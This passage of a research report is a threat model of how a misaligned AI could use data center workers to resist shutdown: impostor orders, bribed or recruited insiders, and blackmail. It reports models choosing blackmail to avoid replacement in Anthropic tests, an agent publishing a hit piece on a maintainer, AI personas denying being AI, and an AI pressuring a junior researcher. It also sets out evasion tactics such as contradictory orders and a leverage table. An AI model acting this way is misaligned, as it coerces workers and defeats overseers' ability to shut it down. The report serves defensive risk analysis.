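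In the best-known case, from early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video call with what seemed to be the financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, the others on the call were AI-generated fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. The employee could have checked the request before sending the money by contacting head office through a number or address they already had.

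People planned the Arup fraud and used AI to produce the faces and voices. The case shows that a convincing fake can overcome an employee's existing suspicion, and that the apparent presence of colleagues can be part of the deception.

Another case involved no fakes. In July 2025 the bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, a contractor that ran its IT help desk, over a hack in August 2023. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), Clorox alleges that a hacker repeatedly phoned the desk, asked for employees' passwords and got them. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, about $50 million of it for remedial work and the rest for products it could not ship.

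Partial transcripts in the suit show help-desk workers resetting passwords without asking for proof of identity, such as an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox had told the desk never to reset a password without authenticating the caller, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). Cognizant responds that Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case go ahead. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true.

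The Clorox case is closer to a data center than Arup is in one respect, because the people on the phone were contractors who had probably never met the client employees they served. Guards and visiting engineers at a site like Abilene are often in that position. But a password reset takes a minute and nobody else sees it, while a job on a cooling system can take hours in front of other people.

### Fake voices and fake friends

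Workers probably could not reliably tell by ear that a caller was an AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 22 people 16 short recordings of scam calls, half by human speakers and half by AI. The listeners classified 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing. Most mistook 75% of the AI clips for human and 62.5% of the human clips for AI, often with moderate or high confidence.

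The study is small, and its clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds. Listeners could not ask questions, and the voices were generic and unfamiliar to them. These conditions are a reasonable match for a guard who takes a call from a stranger at a client company, but a poor match for a technician whose call seems to come from a supervisor of three years, because the AI would have to imitate a particular voice and know what the two had discussed last week.

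Suspicion does not always protect people. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls while expressing doubts. They also describe ViKing, an automated caller that combined a language model with speech and telephone software. In controlled experiments, it obtained sensitive information from people at rates Bhatti and colleagues call substantial.

An AI with more time could invent a colleague instead of impersonating a real one. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, believing both were human. One was an AI that made small typing errors and waited before replying. At the end, each partner asked the participant to install an app. Roughly ten participants (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and roughly four (18%) agreed when the human did. Participants also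 reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

This is limited evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust over time, although *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) calls it direct evidence. The study had only 22 participants, most of them from a university. The AI and human partners recommended different apps under different pretexts, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The human partners were trained for the study and were not professional scammers. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller favor than ignoring a shutdown order.

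The experiment is better evidence of how long an AI can keep up a false identity. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted excuses such as forgetfulness. Some had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them concluded their partner was human. Asking directly would not have helped. The researchers gave three commercial models the same kind of persona and asked each one five versions of the question, 20 times per version. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. Those models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but a misaligned AI would have its own reasons to lie.

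A data center technician may know a remote coordinator only as a name in a chat window. After several months of sensible work orders, the technician would have some trust in the coordinator. An AI that took over the coordinator's account could use that trust without having to build it.

### What asking a colleague can do

Unlike most of the volunteers in these experiments, an on-site worker has other people in the building. An AI can fake a person on a screen, but not the electrician at the next cabinet, who might know that no drill was planned or that the chiller in question is running normally. This makes false claims about the site harder to sustain than false claims about events elsewhere.

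A colleague is less useful for checking who sent an instruction. The message may seem to come from a manager at the AI company whom nobody on the night shift has met. Contractors from different firms may not know who has the authority to order a shutdown, and with high turnover, a technician's colleague may have started only last month. Calling the manager back on a number already on file would expose many impostors, unless the AI also controlled the phone or messaging system.

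The same doubts could help the AI. A real shutdown order for a large AI site would be rare, urgent and expensive, and might come from someone the staff did not know, so it would look much like the frauds that security training teaches people to question. A misaligned AI could send a few contradictory messages, and careful staff might spend an hour working out which order was real while the machines kept running. This could work even if the AI never convinced them that its own instructions were genuine.

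## Could an AI pay or recruit people with physical access?

If a misaligned AI could pay a worker, it would not need to deceive them. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) can already post paid jobs and hire staff. Criminals have bribed company insiders and hired arsonists over the internet, often without meeting them. The evidence, none of it from data centers, covers either AI systems that hire people openly or human strangers who pay people to break the rules.

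### Paid errands for AI agents

RentAHuman is a website, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people for jobs that software cannot do. Workers list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks that the public could see on the site on February 20. Software had posted 99 of them through programmatic channels, which let a program use the site without a browser. The median pay for all the tasks was $25 per worker. The researchers sorted suspicious tasks into six classes:

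| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library and reporting its hours to a program |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
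| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The paper is inconsistent about the total, since these classes contain 35 tasks but its test of screening rules counts 51 abusive ones.

Workers could not tell who was hiring them. The site's data labeled the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Workers also saw only the immediate instructions, so a request to confirm opening hours would look harmless whatever its purpose.

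The study is weaker evidence about autonomous AI than the figure of 99 suggests, because a person can post through a programmatic channel or approve each task that an agent drafts. The timing points to automation in some cases, such as an account that posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, but even then the program may be following a person's plan.

Few of the tasks led to paid work. The paper reports that 295 of the 303 tasks (97.4%) were at least partly filled, but this cannot be right, because it also lists 168 as open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 appears to be the number of filled places, not tasks. A task can offer hundreds of places, and the 303 tasks offered 12,049 in total, so about 2.4% were filled. Another table in the paper gives 0.8%. By either figure, the site had many more willing workers than completed jobs.

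Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, similarly offered his labor for $5 an hour and earned nothing, as he described in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

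The site has since grown to more than 776,000 sign-ups by its own count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). A blog post by Artificial Studio (2026) reports that one person checked 500,000 worker profiles from February and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates. The post is a secondhand source, but it is a reason not to treat sign-ups as available workers.

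Only 14 of the 303 tasks required someone to be at a particular place. One was to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. An AI could use a marketplace like this to hire someone to phone a data center's front desk, photograph its gate or bring a parcel to its loading dock. None of these people would have a badge, so to get someone inside, the AI would have to recruit an existing worker or find a person who could get a job there. High turnover and several layers of contractors might make this easier.

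### AI managers with human staff

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, has let them pay and hire people. In a 2025 trial with Anthropic, an AI ran a vending machine and could pay the lab's staff by the hour to restock it. In 2026 the lab signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI.

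The lab also opened a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help.

These trials are good evidence that people will take a job from an AI and follow its everyday instructions, but poor evidence that they would break rules for one. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended dismissing an employee after months of warnings and extra training, people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

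The café's staff did not always defer to their AI manager, Mona, either. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. The staff set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's strangest orders (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

### Strangers who bribe insiders

Criminals have shown that an outsider can buy an insider's help remotely. Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had obtained the data of thousands of customers, later put at more than 69,000. The criminals used it to impersonate Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over cryptocurrency. Coinbase told Fortune (2025) that they had "solicited overseas agents" to collect the data. These agents were customer support workers, some employed by TaskUs,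 an outsourcing firm with a service center in Indore, India.

The most detailed account of the payments comes from a lawsuit against TaskUs, which Weiss (2025) describes in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*. The complaint alleges that one employee began selling data in September 2024, sometimes photographing as many as 200 customer accounts a day, and that the criminals paid $200 per picture. It also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues until January, and that team leaders and managers took part.

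At $200 each, pictures of the 10,000 accounts allegedly found on her phone would have cost $2 million, but the complaint's estimate of the bribes is at least $500,000, according to Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*. The criminals may not have paid for every picture, or the estimate may be low.

TaskUs says the allegations have no merit. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reports that the company identified two employees who stole data and says they were recruited by a wider criminal campaign that also affected other providers. But TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025, and the complaint says it did so because it could not identify everyone involved.

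If the complaint is right, this is evidence against Lee's view that an AI could not find helpers who would keep its secret for months. The workers kept quiet for about four months, and they did much of the recruiting themselves. They also knew and trusted each other, which in this case helped the scheme spread.

The security company CrowdStrike caught its insider sooner. It dismissed an employee in October 2025 after an internal investigation found that he had shared pictures of his computer screen with outsiders, according to The Stack. The case became public in November. The hackers told reporters they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the company's network. They said he had sent them login data, but CrowdStrike caught him before they could use it.

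The hackers then advertised for more insiders. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found messages on the hackers' Telegram channel listing industries where they wanted help, including telecoms, finance and hotels. Another message tried to reassure employees who might be nervous after the CrowdStrike dismissal. Because they advertised, the hackers didn't have to guess which employees might say yes. An AI could do the same, though a public appeal for data center workers would also alert the operators.

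In both cases the insiders sold information, which a person can photograph at a desk in seconds. Physical work at a data center is usually slower and more visible. The closest equivalent to taking a photograph would be a small act or omission, such as opening a door, leaving a machine connected or failing to pass on an order.

### Sabotage for hire

People have accepted much more serious work from strangers online. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank Globsec counted 151 cases of sabotage, arson and other operations linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. Of the 172 people they identified, 95% had no formal ties to Russian intelligence (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*). Recruiters often use Telegram to offer well-paid jobs to known criminals or people in personal difficulty, starting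 with a simple task. Russia denies involvement.

British courts have examined one of these cases closely. In March 2024, Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer, contacted the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, on Telegram and offered to carry out missions. An account called Privet Bot sent him the address of a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Earl recruited Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah, who recruited his friend Jakeem Rose, according to Counter Terrorism Policing. Mensah and Rose burned the warehouse on March 20, causing about £1 million of damage. The men who went to the warehouse did not know they were working for Wagner, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*.

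The money was modest and unreliable. Earl's messages listed £1,000 for the warehouse fire and £5,000 for each of two more planned fires. But Privet Bot refused to pay for the warehouse fire because Earl had acted without approval, according to the BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner*. The recruits were furious but were soon discussing the next job.

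Their mistakes made them easy to catch. Cameras recorded them, the getaway car was in the driver's name, and Rose left behind a knife with his DNA on it. Mensah had streamed the fire to Earl by video call. Police arrested Earl three weeks later, before the next attack. He received 17 years in prison, and the four other men convicted over the fire received seven to 12 years.

A teenager burned an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024 after agreeing at a secret meeting in Poland to attack shopping centers in Lithuania and Latvia. He was promised €10,000 and a BMW, according to Euronews (2025). Prosecutors attached a claim of €485,000 for the damage, LRT (2025) reported. Euronews' *Lithuania says Russian military intelligence behind Ikea arson attack in Vilnius* (2025) reported that he collected the BMW in Warsaw, but Polskie Radio (2025), citing Mediazona, said that he never received the rewards.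 The authorities arrested him while he was planning another attack in Riga, and a court sentenced him to three years and four months.

In another case the recruiter worked entirely remotely. An investigation by Deutsche Welle and three other broadcasters identified him as a Cuban dance instructor in northern Russia who called himself "Dios". He advertised on Telegram for people with military or surveillance experience, offered $1,500 plus bonuses for completed operations, and recruited at least a dozen people, according to UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet and so is not neutral in the war, but it is summarizing the broadcasters' work.

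Dios found one recruit, a former Colombian soldier, in a Facebook group for people hoping to fight for Ukraine. Dios booked his flights and lodging and sent him a satellite image of two targets in Romania. Police detained the man after he photographed one of the targets but before any fire was set. He said he had never intended to start one and did not know who he was working for. A court sentenced him to six years.

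An AI could have done most of what Dios did, since he worked through advertisements, messages and bookings. But these recruits did not need access, because anyone can approach a warehouse and set fire to it. Keeping an AI running against orders would take somebody who could enter the data center and knew what to do there. Reeves worked as a cleaner at Gatwick Airport, but the plot did not depend on his access there.

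The recruiters could also withstand arrests. *Putin's Sabotage Network Runs on Cash. That Is Also Its Weakness*, a commentary by Jason Jay Smart (2026), describes recruits as disposable because they carry the legal risk while layers of intermediaries shield the handlers. When police arrest one recruit, the campaign continues elsewhere. A misaligned AI that depended on a single site would be much more exposed, because one confession could lead the operator to cut the power.

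### How the sums compare with pay at a data center

The table compares these offers with a salary of $57,600, the average wage in the Abilene developer's agreement with the city, and one of $40,000, a rough assumption for a US guard. Pounds and euros are converted at 2024 exchange rates.

| Offer | In dollars | Time to earn it at $57,600 a year | Time to earn it at $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
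| Median RentAHuman task | $25 | Just under an hour | Just over an hour |
| One photo in the Coinbase complaint | $200 | 7 hours | 10 hours |
| Basic payment in Dios's advertisements | $1,500 | 7 working days | 2 weeks |
| Each further fire planned in London | $6,400 | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Cash promised for the attacks in Lithuania and Latvia | $10,800 | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Access to CrowdStrike's network | $25,000 | 5 months | 7½ months |

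The Coinbase bribes were much larger relative to local pay. The support workers earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so the bribe for one photo was about two weeks' wages. For a worker on the Abilene wage of $57,600, the equivalent would be about $2,200 per photo. The $500,000 in the complaint equaled the yearly pay of more than 100 support workers, which at the Abilene wage would be nearly $6 million. That would be a lot for an individual criminal, though not for a company that builds AI data centers.

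These comparisons probably understate what a technician would demand. Most of the saboteurs were young, and several were already criminals, while a technician has a steady job to lose and could go to prison. The sums also come almost entirely from cases that failed or came to light, and nobody knows what successful bribes cost. However, a technician might charge less for an omission than for an act of sabotage, because being slow to disconnect a machine is easy to pass off as a mistake.

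Some people offered a bribe will refuse and report it, so every failed attempt could expose the AI. It would do best to approach someone with money troubles or a grievance, if it could identify such a person from messages or staff records.

### Where the money would come from

An AI could most easily use money that a company had already given it. Luna's $100,000 would cover the CrowdStrike bribe four times over. An agent that handles purchasing for an AI company or an operator might control much more, and it could pay a contractor through what looked like an ordinary invoice. Finance staff might stop this if they compared invoices with work that someone had seen done.

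Earning money independently has been harder. By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines for Andon Labs and had total sales of just over $14,000, but none had made a meaningful profit, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Models have improved a great deal since, and an AI that can do skilled software work could probably earn a few thousand dollars if it could open an account and find customers. It could also steal money or ask a human supporter for it.

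An AI might not need any money if people will act on a promise of payment. Earl's recruits burned a warehouse for a promise that Privet Bot then broke. On RentAHuman, 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters collect the work during the application stage and never pay. To test this, one of them applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as required, and received nothing. A technician risking a career would be more likely to want some of the money upfront, and would be an angry witness if the AI broke its promise.

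Payment normally leaves a trail. Banks record transfers, and most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of every payment, though it lists addresses instead of names. An investigator who suspected a particular technician could look for unexplained income. But in the published accounts of the cases above, cameras, phones, DNA and messages play a larger role than payments. The trail seems more useful for proving a bribe than for discovering one, and it would probably not help night-shift staff who had to decide within an hour whether a colleague was acting honestly.

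An AI would also leave its own trail, because somebody would have to receive its messages. If it ran on the AI company's servers, the company might have logs of what it wrote, unless the AI had altered them or was running unmonitored.

### Willing helpers

Some people might help an AI without payment because they sympathize with or feel attached to it. They would leave no payment trail and might stay loyal longer than someone who only wanted money.

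Many people have already objected to the loss of a model. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which some ChatGPT users treated as a friend or partner. Users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Users protested again in early 2026 when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. They posted complaints, signed petitions and threatened to cancel subscriptions. None of them is known to have interfered with a data center.

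Those protests were legal and carried little risk, but a technician who kept a retired model running could be fired or prosecuted. Very few of a chatbot's users work in the data centers where it runs. Even a sympathetic technician would have trouble finding the right machines, because copies of a popular model run on many servers, often at several sites. The 2025 protest also succeeded for a while without any insider. An AI with many devoted users might therefore gain more from a public campaign than from a secret helper.

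At least one insider has broken company rules out of sympathy for an AI. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations with it and said he had put it in touch with a lawyer. Google dismissed him for violating its data security policies. He acted openly and did not try to interfere with the company's computers, but his case shows that people with technical knowledge can also feel this kind of sympathy.

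Recruits can be motivated by sympathy as well as money. Earl's messages showed support for Russia's war, according to CNN, and he approached Privet Bot himself. He had his first target within days. A person who already felt loyal to an AI could likewise volunteer, so the AI wouldn't have to risk approaching strangers.

The chance that a site has a worker who would seriously break the rules for an AI depends on how rare such people are, which nobody has measured. If they make up a share *q* of workers and are spread at random, the chance that a staff of *n* includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 800 workers, the rough estimate for Abilene at full size, the chance is about 55% if one person in 1,000 would do it and 8% if one in 10,000 would. The AI would also have to find this person, who would need to be on shift at the right time and have access to the right equipment. For example,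 a guard attached to a chatbot could open a door for it but probably could not restart a chiller.

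## Could an AI threaten or blackmail staff?

An AI that could not deceive or pay a worker might threaten one. AI models have chosen blackmail in experiments, and in 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a person who had rejected its work. These cases suggest what an AI might do, but the evidence on whether a threatened guard or technician would give in comes from threats made by people.

### The 2025 blackmail experiments

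In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The tests were simulations, so no real person received a threat. In the best-known one, a model worked as an agent at a fictional company and could read the company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or threatening to expose the affair.

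*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme test, an executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models were willing to let the executive die if the executive planned to replace them and had aims that conflicted with their own. The setting resembles a data center, but the test measured willingness to remove an obstacle and did not measure coercion.

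Critics object that the scenarios were contrived and left the models few other options. Anthropic largely agreed, calling the server-room test "extremely contrived" and saying that a model in real use would usually have other options, such as raising the problem with its users. But it replied that models from different developers had behaved similarly, which suggested a general risk, and that the models had chosen blackmail after reasoning that it was their best option, not by accident.

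That reply is good evidence that the behavior was not one company's mistake, but it doesn't show how often such a situation would arise. A model chose blackmail in 96% of runs when its only real alternative was to be replaced. A misaligned AI in a data center would usually have a safer option, such as letting staff carry on with normal repairs. Its situation would be closest to the experiment if somebody had ordered a shutdown and the AI had no other way to delay it.

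### What newer models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never blackmailed anyone in this test. The company traced the earlier blackmail mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not cover tasks in which a model uses software tools. In a longer paper with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction.

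Researchers tried several ways to reduce misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4 and tested how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training it on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked equally well with a small fraction of the data, although those conversations looked nothing like the tests.

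A score of zero can still be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. They also say that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. The later models had no such training, so their zeros are better evidence. Models may also behave well because they recognize a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested.

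A small replication, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), ran the blackmail scenario 24 times across four models. In every run, the model refused or ran out of space while refusing. With so few runs, the true blackmail rate could still be as high as about 12%, and the paper recommends testing harder and less public scenarios.

Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in 2026 models. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member. The model was obeying a user with bad intentions, but a misaligned AI would need the same skill to find material for blackmailing a technician.

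Another of their simulations more closely resembles how an AI might pressure a worker without making a threat. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assisted a fictional team at Anthropic and came to believe the company had published a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the company's systems blocked its email to outside auditors. Atlas then turned to Jenny, a frightened junior researcher. It gave her the evidence, told her the files might soon disappear, and promised, "You wouldn't be alone." It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. Eventually it drafted a message for her, and she posted it to people outside the company.

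Atlas had a legitimate concern, and Jenny contacted it several times herself. But another AI played Jenny, so the simulation does not show how a real employee would have reacted. The blackmail tests have the same limitation, because no human had to decide whether to give in. Lynch and colleagues list protecting another model among the motives, so an AI that pressured staff might not be the one facing shutdown.

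### The attack on a software maintainer

The target in the best-documented real case was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in any new contribution. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI a personality and leave it to work on the internet.

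The agent responded by publishing a roughly 1,100-word attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent searched his past work and personal information, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. He sees the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

It is uncertain how much a human steered this. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. By this account, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and told the agent to "act more professional" only after the agent reported criticism. The operator also published the agent's personality file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down, but did not mention attacking people. The Decoder's *The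 operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Records of the agent's activity support part of this account. Shambaugh found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the operator could have sent it instructions during that time, and nobody can check the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more cautious. It calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had faked much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network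 for such agents.

The attack did not persuade Shambaugh to accept the code, and he began writing a public reply the same day. The agent apologized but kept submitting code to other projects until its account became inactive. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post but not his.

He was also unusually well prepared, because he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' websites and had the time and skill to respond. Because he knew the writer was an AI, he did not worry that an obsessive person might hurt him. A guard who faced a similar attack from an unknown sender would not have that reassurance, so an AI has a reason to pose as a human.

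The case is evidence that an AI agent can attack someone who gets in its way, but it was not blackmail. Blackmail depends on a threat of future harm, and this agent published everything at once, so it had nothing left to threaten him with.

### What an AI could hold over a worker

Nobody has tested which threats would work on data center staff. Judging by how workplaces usually operate, an AI's options would be roughly these:

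| Leverage | What the AI would need | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| A private secret | Access to messages or personnel files | Many people have no secret that they would commit a crime to protect |
| An earlier breach of the rules | Proof that the worker took a bribe or skipped a required check | An employer may treat an early confession leniently |
| Immigration status | Knowledge of the worker's papers, or influence over an employer who sponsors them | Officials make the decision, often slowly |
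| Debt | Knowledge of the debt, or a way to delay the worker's pay | The worker may be easier to pay than to threaten |
| Shifts, pay or access badges | Control of the software that manages them | A manager can reverse the change |
| A false accusation | Believable fake messages or pictures | An innocent worker has a reason to complain at once |

An AI assistant with access to company email might come across personal secrets while working, as the models did in Anthropic's test. It would probably learn more about office staff than about guards and technicians, who write fewer messages and often work for another company. A contractor's personnel file may be on a system that the AI company's software cannot reach.

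Control over shifts and badges is a source of leverage more specific to data centers. About a quarter of the operators in Uptime Institute's survey would let an AI arrange shifts. Such an AI might not need to threaten anyone, because it could move a difficult engineer to another night. Most workers would see this as a routine schedule change. A threat to cut someone's hours is easier to resist if a human has the final say, as at Andon Labs' AI-run shop.

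Contractors are probably more exposed to threats than direct employees. A security firm may move a guard to another site because a client complains, without looking closely at the complaint, so a guard whose visa or rent depends on the job might take even a vague threat seriously.

### Insiders whom people have coerced

Criminals have forced insiders to help them with very little warning. In December 2004, a gang took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast and held their families hostage. The next day, the officials went to work as instructed, spent the whole working day among colleagues without raising the alarm, and helped the gang remove about £26.5 million from the bank's vault. An AI would need similar cooperation from a technician for one night. But the gang had armed men in the officials' homes, and an AI would need human accomplices to make that kind of threat.

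Blackmail over a secret can last much longer. In the mid-1950s, Soviet intelligence photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. He passed secrets to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1962. He could not have reported the blackmail without confessing to a crime, and the Soviets also paid him.

The same method failed against Joseph Alsop, an American newspaper columnist whom Soviet agents photographed with a man in Moscow in 1957. He refused to cooperate and told American officials. But Alsop was not an insider, and he had powerful friends to turn to, while a night guard employed by a subcontractor might not know whom to tell.

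At ports such as Antwerp and Rotterdam, drug traffickers pay dockworkers for help with containers and then threaten those who want to stop. An AI could similarly threaten to expose a technician who had accepted one small payment from it, since it would have proof of the payment.

There seems to be no published figure for how often coerced insiders report the threat. Employers have little reason to publicize threats that workers reported at once, and successful coercion may never be discovered, so the true reporting rate could be higher or lower than known cases suggest.

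### Why a threat is hard to keep up

Unlike a bribed worker, who has a reason to keep quiet, a threatened worker has a reason to want the blackmailer caught. Each day of compliance also gives the worker more to confess, which may keep some people silent but push others to confess sooner.

The longer an AI has to keep coercing staff, and the more of them it has to coerce, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If, to take an invented figure, a coerced worker had a 2% chance of reporting the threat in any given week, the chance of that worker staying silent for a year would be 0.98⁵², or about 35%. If the AI had to coerce all four of the people needed to cover one post around the clock, and each decided independently, the chance that none would report it within a year would be about 1.5%.

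The strength of a threat also depends on whether the AI can carry it out. Unlike a human blackmailer, who is usually out of the victim's reach, an AI may be running on machines that the victim can disconnect. An electrician who understood this could end the threat by cutting the power, unless the AI had copies elsewhere or had arranged for someone else to release the secret. Most workers could not rule out those possibilities, and a guard would usually have no access to the switchgear.

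A worker who reported anonymous threats might not expose the AI. The worker would probably describe the sender as a human criminal, and the employer might call the police and tighten access to the building but leave the machines running. The AI would lose its hold over that worker, but it could still have days or weeks before anyone asked whether the sender was a person.

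## Would technicians and guards notice that something was wrong?

Workers whom an AI has bribed or threatened know that something is wrong, but workers it has deceived, and the colleagues of any of these workers, have to work that out from what they see and hear. They could notice some physical signs of misuse, mainly after somebody has ordered a shutdown, but they have almost no way to tell what a computation is for. Nobody seems to have tested whether data center staff would notice misuse. The nearest evidence comes from people who supervised remote engineers, guarded a nuclear site or opened a dormitory door.

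### What staff can see from the floor

Most of the visible signs are mismatches between the building and its records. The list below follows from what each group of workers does, not from a study:

| Sign | Who might notice it | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment missing from the inventory | Server technicians | The inventory is out of date |
| A delivery that nobody expected | Guards and loading-dock staff | Another company on the site ordered it |
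| Heat or power use in a hall that should be idle | Electrical and cooling engineers | Somebody is running tests |
| A work order for a machine that is due to be switched off | Server technicians | The order is an old one |
| A message that contradicts a shutdown order | Control-room staff | The plan has changed |

On a campus that several companies share, and where crews are still building, innocent versions of these signs are probably common. A misaligned AI also might cause none of them, because it could run on servers that are already installed and busy. Even if it started using idle machines, the extra power would be hard to spot at a large site. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 1,000 H100-equivalents doing unauthorized work would add about 0.2% to the campus's computing load.

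A shutdown order makes the signs clearer if it covers a whole hall, because a technician who walks in will hear any servers that are still running. But the people in charge may want to stop only one model and leave the rest of the hall serving customers. The hall would then look and sound normal whether or not the model had stopped.

### Why two jobs can look identical

A technician standing at the rack sees the same lights whether a model is answering a customer's question about taxes or planning how to get around the company's security. Both tasks use the same program and the same model weights, and only the text going in and out is different. In both cases the accelerators spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, so they draw about the same power and give off about the same heat.

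Training a model and serving it to users can produce different patterns of power use, so an experienced engineer might be able to tell which was running, but the pattern wouldn't show whether anyone had authorized it.

Colocation companies cannot see how busy their clients' servers are, according to Donnellan and colleagues, and only about 42% of other operators collect server-utilization data for sustainability purposes. IT teams do monitor utilization for their own work, but they cannot tell what a server is doing from the fact that it is running at 90% of its capacity. To find out, the AI company's staff have to look at the account that started the job or the text that the model is processing.

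### When the readings are false

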